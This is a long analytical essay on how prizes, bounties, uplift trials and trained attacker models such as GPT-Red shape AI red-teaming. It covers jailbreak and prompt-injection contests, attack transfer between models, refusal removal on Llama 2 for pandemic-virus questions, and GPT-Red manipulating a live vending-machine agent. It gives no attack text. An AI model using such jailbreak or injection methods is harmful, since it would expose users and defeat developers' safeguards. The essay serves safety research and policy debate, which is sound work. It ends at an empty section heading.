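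The contest run by Nasr and colleagues rewarded refinement. Once somebody had beaten a challenge, the organisers knew that the defence could fail, and the $200 prize then rewarded people for shortening the attack. The organisers penalised length because they thought it would encourage innovation and give them better data. Perhaps it did, but a contestant could also win by trimming a familiar attack. The organisers also ran an automated attacker on similar tasks and, at a glance, saw no completely new strategy in its output, but that observation doesn't cover the human entries.

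If real attackers already know most of these techniques, the contests add less danger than the number of successes suggests. In the earlier calculation, q is high for a familiar technique because attackers would probably have tried it anyway. The main concern is the few attacks that work almost everywhere.

### Attacks that work on other models

The organisers of both Gray Swan contests reran successful attacks on other models. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the agent challenge and tried them on 19 models. Most of the models failed on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. One template, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded on 33% to 58% of tasks across five models.

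In the prompt injection round, the best attacks came from the hardest target, Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants broke it so rarely that it supplied only 44 of the 2,679 attacks chosen for the rerun, but Dziemian and colleagues found that those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that broke Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus. The researchers argue that an attack strong enough to get past thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share.

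Newer models are not always safe from old attacks. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest but still failed on 16% of the selected attacks, down from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results complicate the case for contests that target only the best-defended systems. The developers of those systems learn the most from such contests and usually sponsor them, but the same attacks work on weaker models, including some whose developers may never see the data. If an attack on Opus leaked, Anthropic might already have defended against it, while users of other models would still be exposed.

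The transfer figures make the attacks look more general than they would if each person had attacked a single model, because contestants could reuse an idea from one model on another during the contest. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Even so, the attacks that worked on other models meet the test suggested earlier for a new technique.

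### How techniques spread among contestants

A good attack can also spread from person to person. Bozdemir and colleagues presented their contest as evidence of how quickly strategies spread in competition, and the players were fast. Half of the active players solved their first challenge within about 19 minutes of opening one. The median time to a first solution was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but that mostly reflects when people started playing. The number of solutions rose fastest in the first 48 hours and then levelled off.

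The logs show when each player solved a challenge, but not where the idea came from. A player who needed 19 minutes might have known the technique already, worked it out on the spot or heard it from a friend. Since most of the techniques were already well known, prior knowledge seems the most likely explanation for how players solved the easy challenges. To measure copying, an organiser would have to check whether distinctive phrases from one player's entries later appeared in other players' entries.

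Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for near-identical wording and found five templates that each worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks that used the largest template, and together these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next three templates also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth.

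The best templates apparently didn't spread during the contest. Contestants competing for money have a good reason to keep a winning template private until it ends. The nine people who used the fifth template may have copied each other or, as the researchers suggest, started from the same well-known technique. A search for similar wording would also miss anyone who took an idea and thoroughly rewrote it.

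Contests also seem to teach skill, which is harder to keep private than a template. When Gray Swan opened its contest platform in 2024, the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Its Discord chat server grew to about 15,000 members. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents now require much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. The company has responded by training newcomers on a new platform, which offers beginners' challenges, certificates and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Fredrikson thought that an undergraduate with no technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

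Gray Swan needs skilled testers for its business, so it has a reason to train them. These testers may also be valuable to defenders, and anyone can already learn many of the same lessons by practising on a public chatbot. The published contest results don't cover what participants did afterwards, including how many went into security work, how many stopped and whether any misused what they had learned.

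The results from Nasr and colleagues may show learning within a contest. They paired each defended challenge with an undefended one with the same task, and on several models contestants succeeded more often when the defence was present. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with one defence. Practice on one version may have helped contestants with the other. Better contestants may also have concentrated on the defended version, or the defence may have made the model worse.

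### What organisers publish

The SaTML organisers published a dataset of more than 137,000 conversations so that other researchers could study prompt injection. Later organisers have been more careful. Zou and colleagues planned to release test cases from the agent challenge but keep the leaderboard private, partly to discourage misuse and partly to stop developers from training their models on the answers. Their paper also includes a few attacks that worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break in that contest. The sponsoring companies received all the attacks.

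Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software without most of the attacks. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and only the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. This choice protected users of the closed models, but anybody can download Qwen and keep using it, and its developer can't repair copies that people already have. The researchers presumably thought that attacks that worked only on weaker models would do little harm.

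They also described the 27 strategies in general terms and ranked them by success rate, with separate rankings for different companies' models. A ranking can be what Bostrom called an attention hazard, because it shows attackers where to start. But it also shows developers what to fix first, and many of the strategies were already known, so publishing it seems reasonable.

Nasr and colleagues defended a more open approach. They admitted that someone could misuse their automated attack methods, but thought withholding them would be more dangerous. The designers of many defences they tested had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, usually because they had tried only a fixed list of old attacks. Developers who believed those numbers would have relied on protection that didn't exist. This is a strong reason to publish the result that a defence fails, but a weaker reason to publish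 every attack that beat it, although other researchers need some examples to check the result.

Attacks that stay private can remain useful for a long time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests new models with attacks from 19 public contests, and keeps the test items secret so that they don't end up in training data. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Buyers and regulators can use these figures to compare models without seeing the attacks. But one company therefore holds a large collection of attacks on most of the leading models, and that collection would be valuable to a thief.

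### OpenAI's biology bounty

When the possible harm is a biological weapon, developers have mostly preferred private bounties to public contests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The jailbreak had to be a single prompt that worked in a new conversation and didn't set off OpenAI's moderation system. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

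Both main prizes required answers to the same ten questions. The extra $15,000 therefore paid for reusability, since a single prompt that works on all ten is likely to work on other questions too.

OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and track record, and described their plan in 150 words. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Testing began in September 2025, when GPT-5 was already in public use, so attackers could have been looking for the same jailbreaks at the same time.

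OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme in July 2026. The programme accepts applications at any time and still requires a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. This reward covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 after that. A continuing programme gives participants longer to develop an attack and gives OpenAI a way to receive reports whenever it releases a new model.

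The announcement doesn't give the number of successful jailbreaks in earlier rounds or a reason for the higher reward. OpenAI may have needed to pay more because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or it may have thought them more dangerous as its models improved. It may also have wanted more applicants. Each explanation implies something different about how people respond to the money, and outsiders can't tell which is correct.

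The agreement reduces the chance of a leak, but it also restricts warnings to other companies. The public contests showed that attacks on well-defended models often work on others. If that is also true of biological jailbreaks, a participant might find one that defeats several companies' models, and the other companies would be warned only if OpenAI told them or let the participant do so. Warnings between competitors, which the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* favoured, would then depend on the company that paid for the bounty.

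### Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic has published much more about its bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of a safeguard that monitors conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test each version, Anthropic gave participants eight target questions and asked them to find one strategy for getting detailed answers to all of them. An automated grader compared each answer with what the model would have written without the safeguard. Participants earned more for each question they got answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

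For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that worked on fewer questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each further answer that contained at least three-quarters of the detail of an unprotected model's answer. This gave participants a reason to concentrate on the most reusable attacks and to get as much harmful detail from them as possible.

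Cunningham and colleagues explain this by saying that universal jailbreaks are particularly concerning. Somebody trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so these jailbreaks are the most worth fixing. A developer that paid equally for every jailbreak would probably receive many minor ones and spend its time on them.

The results don't show a large number of universal jailbreaks after the change. In this table, a jailbreak is "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

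| Version of the safeguard | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third, new payment rule | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Fourth, new payment rule | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

These results don't show that higher rewards discouraged people. Anthropic was also improving the safeguard, and it replaced four of the eight questions. It gave participants test questions and the grading criteria, which improved the quality of their submissions, and it changed how they got access to the model. Any of these changes could have affected the results. The numbers are also very small. One more serious jailbreak would have doubled the fourth version's rate per attempt, making it slightly higher than the third's.

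Participants who jailbroke the first version on all eight questions reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the one person who did so against the second reported 100. At $25,000, 27 hours of work would pay more than $900 an hour, but only for those who succeeded. Against the fourth version, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, so most of them presumably earned little or nothing. Fayrer's point about cobras applies here too, because developers have to offer more money to make the attempt worthwhile as safeguards improve.

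Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure. The outside experts' success also shows that at least some universal jailbreaks would have existed without Anthropic's cash prizes, although such experts are often paid in other ways.

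Anthropic trained its safeguards on data from some bounty participants and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from others. It published an outline and an illustration of two kinds of attack that had got past the first version, but only after building a replacement designed to stop them. Those attacks also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The researchers warned that someone could probably find a method that reduced the model's ability less, because the two attacks differed so much in their effect.

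Some participants may have wanted free access to the model more than the bounty. When Anthropic counted attempts, it left out people whose requests its safeguards had rarely blocked, since they might have been using the model for other purposes. It later changed how it gave participants access, partly to prevent misuse. Free use of a good model is a small reward compared with $35,000, but participants received it even if they never found a jailbreak.

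### What people would have found without prizes

None of these contests or bounties had a comparison group without prizes, so organisers know how many attacks they received but not how many of those the same people would have made without a prize, or someone else would have made a month later.

Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people regularly break leading models and post the results on social media, where nobody is offering them a prize. Kahn reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacks that easy would probably have appeared without the contest. But Fredrikson said that the platform's community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people involved, which suggests there is a limit to how much people will do unpaid now that the work is more difficult.

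The prompt injection round, by contrast, may have produced an attack that would not have appeared elsewhere soon. Only one of the 464 contestants produced the template that worked in 21 scenarios, although the others were competing for the same prizes and had three weeks to find it. But the template's author may have developed it in earlier work, in which case the contest gave the organisers access to an attack that already existed.

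Automated attackers could make the prizes matter less. Nasr and colleagues gave the same 29 tasks to human contestants and an automated search. The contestants as a group completed all of them, the best individual who tried all 29 completed 75%, and the automated search completed 69%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to find such weaknesses at a larger scale. If attackers can run similar systems, they will find many of the same flaws whether or not anyone holds a contest.

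Organisers could measure the effect of prizes directly. In a monthly series, they could choose at random which scenarios carry prize money and leave the others open for practice, then compare the number of successful attacks in each group, how new they are and how well they transfer. This would not show how many people join only because there is money somewhere in the contest, so the organisers would also need to hold some rounds without prizes.

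## What studies of human uplift measure and what they create

Unlike the contests and bounties, uplift studies include a comparison group, so they can estimate how much difference an AI model makes. But they also give participants practice and often produce written material that would not otherwise exist.

### How a trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices with some education. They leave out experts, who could already do much of the task, and sometimes complete beginners, who couldn't act on good advice. They assign each person at random to AI plus the internet or to the internet alone. If people could choose, the more motivated ones might pick the AI, and their better results would look like uplift. The internet group needs proper access to search engines and reference works, because attackers have these too.

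Both groups then do the same task. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so they write a plan or do laboratory work with harmless materials instead. Experts score the results without knowing which group produced them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which staff checked every plan and removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before the experts saw it.

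Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also having the AI do the task alone. If the AI scores as well as the people using it, they may just be passing on its answers. If it scores better, they aren't using its full capabilities, and a more skilled user could probably do more harm than the trial suggests.

The last step is to compare the groups. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. This ratio can give a very different impression from a simple difference, as these invented results show.

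| Task | Internet only | AI plus internet | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 of 100 succeed | 4 of 100 succeed | 3 points | 4.0 |
| Easy | 40 of 100 succeed | 60 of 100 succeed | 20 points | 1.5 |

AI looks more dangerous on the hard task when judged by the ratio, but on the easy task when judged by the difference. If 1,000 people attempted each task with AI, 30 more would succeed at the hard task and 200 more at the easy one than without it. Which is worse depends on how much harm each success would do, which neither number measures. The hard task's ratio is also fragile, since one more success in the internet group would halve it.

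If nobody in the internet group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made somebody capable of something they couldn't do before. But in a trial with eight people in each group, a single success with AI could make the ratio infinite. They also think ratios allow comparisons between trials with different measures, including quality scores. This is true only if zero on the scale means no performance at all. Scores of 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 give a ratio of 2, but on a scale from 0 to 9 the same answers would score 1 and 3, giving a ratio of 3. Readers therefore need both groups' scores as well as the ratio.

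### Trials of written plans

Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public evaluations in which people used language models on harmful tasks. Eight concerned chemical, biological or similar weapons, and the other was a cybersecurity exercise with 62 volunteers from Meta. Four have no reported sample size, and only OpenAI published its data. The table shows five of the nine, with figures from Vaccaro and colleagues' review except for the size of the Claude Opus 4 trial, which comes from Gupta and colleagues.

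| Trial | Participants | Task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 (not significant) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Research questions about biological threats | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Not given | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.1 (significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.5 (significant) |
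| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Not given | Reconstruct a virus | 1.97 (significance not given) |

The first two studies, by the American research institute RAND and by OpenAI, are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. Anthropic ran its trials to help decide which safeguards its models needed. It published the Opus 4 result in May 2025, the same month it introduced stronger safeguards for that model.

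These trials were too small to give precise ratios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in its own trial but 1.5, which was not statistically significant, when Anthropic retested it alongside Opus 4. With eight to ten people in a group, two or three unusually good plans could make that much difference. It was still reasonable for Anthropic to act on such weak evidence, because relaxing safeguards later is easier than undoing a biological attack. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying.

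Amazon's trial was much larger. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts scored the plans. One group wrote plans with an unreleased model and another wrote them with only the internet. A third group wrote plans without the model and later revised them with it. The trial could therefore test whether AI helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve one.

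In each of the four areas, the experts judged that at least 19% of the plans written with the model contained expert-level instructions. But a model can give excellent instructions without adding much to what people could find online. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range for both new and revised plans. Uplift met this standard only for the radiological plans, and biology was the least concerning area.

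The test was demanding, so a model that greatly helped beginners write a first plan but couldn't improve an existing one would have passed as safe. Gupta and colleagues also used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks. On the other hand, people who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them, and no group spent those hours revising without the model. Some of the improvement on the second day may therefore have come from the extra time rather than the model.

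Novices may gain more from AI when the task is to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also done four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

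### What happened in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site tested whether this kind of help carries over to practical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Staff taught them laboratory safety and how to use AI, but not the techniques they needed.

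The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, but weak evidence against a twofold one.

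The other results were more favourable to AI. On the easiest of the central tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

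One explanation for the modest effect is that practical skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the advice was often wrong. It also finds that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A new trial might therefore show more uplift, although the participants would still have to carry out the advice by hand.

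The only comparable earlier work, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), reports a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 model with people using only the internet. The pilot had ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices miss the people AI would help most.

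### What a trial leaves behind

The Active Site trial produced people with new skills. About 95 of the 153 participants completed the cell-growing task. If those with AI had succeeded only as often as those without it, the total would have been about 85. Far more participants therefore learned the task through access to a laboratory, materials and eight weeks of practice than through AI.

Whether this matters depends partly on how well inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that it protects little, because the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, both AI's help with the basic task and the training the trial provided are more worrying than the low completion rate suggests. But universities teach the same skills to far more people every year. Half the participants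 were already studying biological subjects, so many of them would probably have learned to grow cells anyway.

To limit the risks, Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and tasks that didn't fit together into a procedure for making a dangerous virus. An ethics board approved the protocol. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and then authorised publication. The advisory board wasn't completely independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Unlike contestants in a jailbreak bounty, they couldn't earn more by producing something more dangerous.

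Researchers have published much less about screening for bad intentions. Hong and colleagues' eligibility criteria covered age, availability, English, inexperience and willingness to follow the rules. Amazon's trial asked people about their citizenship and any military affiliation, but Gupta and colleagues describe the vetting as a check that participants had the right level of education. These criteria keep experts out of an experiment on novices, but they would do little to keep out someone who wanted to learn how to hurt people. Such a person would, however, have easier ways to learn than a supervised eight-week trial.

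Amazon's trial produced more hazardous documents, though it didn't teach laboratory skills. Participants wrote or revised 353 attack plans with the model's help and had 6,829 conversations with it. A plan that experts have scored highly is more useful to an attacker than an unscored one, and the conversations show which questions got useful answers. Amazon used the findings to train the model not to give the same kinds of help, and updated the filters around it. When the company repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. Gupta and colleagues published average scores but not the plans.

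Scoring guides range from harmless to very dangerous. Amazon's experts rated each part of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Publishing these criteria does little harm, because they don't contain the right answers. But some studies score people against a list of everything a successful attacker would need to know, and that list could be more useful to an attacker than any participant's work.

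The models can also be hazardous. Active Site's participants used models without the safety classifiers that normally check for dangerous requests. They had access only during study hours, on devices that the researchers provided and monitored. Amazon's participants used its unreleased model under a false name. In both cases the company could end access when the trial finished, which it couldn't do with a model whose weights were public.

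None of these precautions covers what participants do after the study. Active Site last followed up on the final day of the trial, and Gupta and colleagues don't describe any later contact with the people who planned attacks for their study. A survey six months later probably wouldn't identify anybody who had misused what they learned, since that person could lie. But it could show how many participants had gone into biology or security work. Repeating the harmless tasks would show how much skill they had kept, and testing them without AI would show whether the AI had taught them anything or only helped them at the time.

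### The 2023 hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by researchers from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They asked 17 people, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists and use a model whose weights anybody could download to find out how to obtain a virus that had caused a historical pandemic. The researchers chose the virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so they thought it would probably fail to spread if released.

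Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, which Meta had released that summer. One was Meta's own version. Gopal and colleagues made the other, which they called "Spicy", from a version that outside developers had trained for about $200 to ignore ethical objections. They then spent about $20 training it further on virology papers.

Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered version nearly always tried. Nobody found everything they needed in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close. Whenever participants missed something important, the researchers asked the altered model about it themselves, and it supplied the answer each time.

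The study's most dangerous product was probably the researchers' scoring guide. They had used public sources to work out several ways of getting the virus, then listed the information each one required. This list was more complete than anything the participants produced. The researchers kept it private, along with most of the conversations, and said they would consider requests for more transcripts individually. MIT's ethics board classed the study as exempt from its usual review, but such boards mainly protect the people who take part in research, so the exemption is weak evidence about the danger to everyone else.

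The essay *Propaganda or Science* criticised the study for not having a group that used only a search engine. The researchers had built their list from public sources, so an expert could find the information without AI, but nobody knew how much of it a novice could find. The essay also argued that lack of information might not be the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. If the practical work is much harder, an AI model that only supplies information adds little to the danger.

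Another objection was that the extra training on virology papers might have made the model more helpful, in which case the training might be partly responsible. Gopal and colleagues said in a revised version of their paper that the training had not appreciably improved the model, but the critic pointed out that they reported no experiment comparing the model with and without it.

One of the researchers replied that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had considered one but decided against it. The researcher also agreed the results didn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the paper's main argument about future models, which might work like cheap expert tutors. In the blog post *Public Weights?* (2023), a SecureBio colleague liked much of the paper but thought the researchers hadn't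 decided what they were trying to say.

The hackathon showed that people could cheaply remove the refusals from a public model. Showing this required neither an internet-only group nor a pandemic virus. The researchers could have used something that the original model refused to discuss but that would do little harm if it leaked. The researcher who replied to the critic explained that a demonstration with non-experts made the danger clearer to policymakers than a statement from experts would have. That is a real benefit, but choosing a frightening example made the study more persuasive without making it better evidence of uplift. An internet-only group would have improved the evidence, though it would also have sent more people looking for the same information.

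### Do harmless tasks make the evidence weaker?

A safer experiment can provide stronger evidence of what people can actually do, as the two largest trials show. Amazon's participants planned real kinds of attack but never carried them out, so the experts had to guess whether the plans would work. Active Site's participants used harmless materials but had to carry out the laboratory work successfully. Amazon's tasks were closer to the real danger and produced more hazardous material, but they provided weaker evidence of ability.

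Some of the Active Site trial's limitations had little to do with safety. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the work. A longer and more expensive trial could ask novices to order harmless materials and set up their own equipment. This might increase the measured uplift if AI is good at planning and purchasing, or reduce it if more people fail before AI can help them.

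Other limitations are harder to remove. The tasks were separate for safety, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project, which may be where a novice would need the most help. Volunteers also don't have to work in secret or avoid the police. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since real attackers might have better tools or more skill with AI. Developers can explore that worst case by training a model further on dangerous material, but this creates its own hazards.

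Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well a substitute task predicts performance on other tasks. They would describe each task by features such as complexity and required expertise, then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. In their detailed example, researchers measure uplift on both the substitute and the dangerous task, though the substitute is meant to avoid measuring the dangerous one. Elsewhere they suggest testing the predictions on other tasks first. Their example of a good enough prediction is one that explains more than a quarter of the variation in results. That could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained, which isn't a very reassuring basis for predicting who could make a weapon.

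A more modest experiment would give the same novices a written version and a laboratory version of one harmless procedure. If AI greatly improved their written answers but only slightly improved their practical results, researchers would know to give less weight to other written trials. The gap between the 4.16-fold improvement on computer tasks and the roughly 1.4-fold estimate in the laboratory suggests they could deserve much less weight. But those trials used different people and tasks, so nobody can calculate how much less from the results published so far.

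## Building dangerous models in order to test

Bounties and contests pay people to attack models that already exist. Some developers go further and train a model to be better at causing harm, to measure the harm or practise defending against it. The reward is part of the training, so it can create an ability directly, as the developers intend. It's harder to tell how much the training adds to what the model could already do, and whether the results stay in the laboratory.

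### An attacker that trains against its targets

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. OpenAI called this the largest documented safety training run.

In each round of training, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and a place to put its attack, such as an email the agent is about to read. It can try drafts on the agent before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the agent earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original job. An attack that depends on changing something no real attacker could reach earns nothing. The training process then adjusts both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in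 later rounds.

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker tended to settle on a few tricks. OpenAI therefore trained it against many models at once, which taught it to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

Part of the training rewarded GPT-Red for jailbreaks. Its score rose as the target's answer came closer to the most harmful answer possible, much as Anthropic's bounty paid extra for detail. OpenAI's topics for these jailbreaks include biological, chemical and cyber risks. GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and OpenAI plans to train it on them more.

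### How much the training added

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's first prompt injection round, using scenarios unlike those in its training. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red's training doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote an attack without trying it on the target, and much better once it could practise. Anyone with access to a capable model and a target could arrange this practice. OpenAI also cautioned that people might think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

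A smaller test separates the effect of training from that of practice more cleanly. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten tasks that required making a coding agent leak data. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so most of the difference must come from that training. Ten tasks are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result is direct evidence that rewarding successful attacks produced a better attacker.

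An early version of GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection that OpenAI called novel and that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Stronger attacks like this one emerged later in training, after the targets had learned to resist simpler ones. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers discovered the same attack at about the same time. This suggests that the attack would have been discovered at about the same time without GPT-Red, though the same may not be true of GPT-Red's other attacks.

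### The defence and the attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the new class of attacks now succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than through a web page or file. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, so the model hadn't become safer simply by refusing more.

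The 0.05% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-5.6 had practised against the same attacker. OpenAI kept its strongest attacks and some types of task out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in tests using these. Real products have further protections that these tests leave out, so an attacker outside the company would probably do worse.

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. Smaller controlled experiments provide better evidence. OpenAI trained some targets against fixed attackers and others against an attacker that kept improving, and the second group became more robust, and did so faster. If that result holds for the full-sized models, OpenAI couldn't have got the same protection without building the better attacker.

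Testing this way therefore requires someone to build the attacker and keep it secure. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that criminals can't use what it calls "the malicious capabilities we specifically train into GPT‑Red". However, after practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered that for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested. The experiment was sensible and the stakes were low, but it connected the attacker to a real system. The escape that OpenAI disclosed in the same month gives outsiders some reason to ask how well the company contains GPT-Red.

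Someone who stole GPT-Red could use it on models that have never trained against it. OpenAI observed that attacks like those in the new class work on "a wide range of models", and its paper includes examples of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 had been trained to resist them, but other companies' models hadn't had the same training.

Recreating GPT-Red would be much harder than stealing it, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.5's weights and few organisations could afford the computing power. But the general idea is public. Three months earlier, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA had proposed a way to train attacking models that can pursue goals not included in their training, in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. OpenAI therefore wasn't the only company working on such models.

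On balance the project looks worthwhile for OpenAI's users, as long as nobody steals GPT-Red. OpenAI had already updated Atlas, its web browser, after an earlier automated attacker found another new class of attacks. But OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. A theft would therefore do more harm with each generation, and security that is adequate for GPT-Red may not be enough for its successors.

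### Training a model to do its worst

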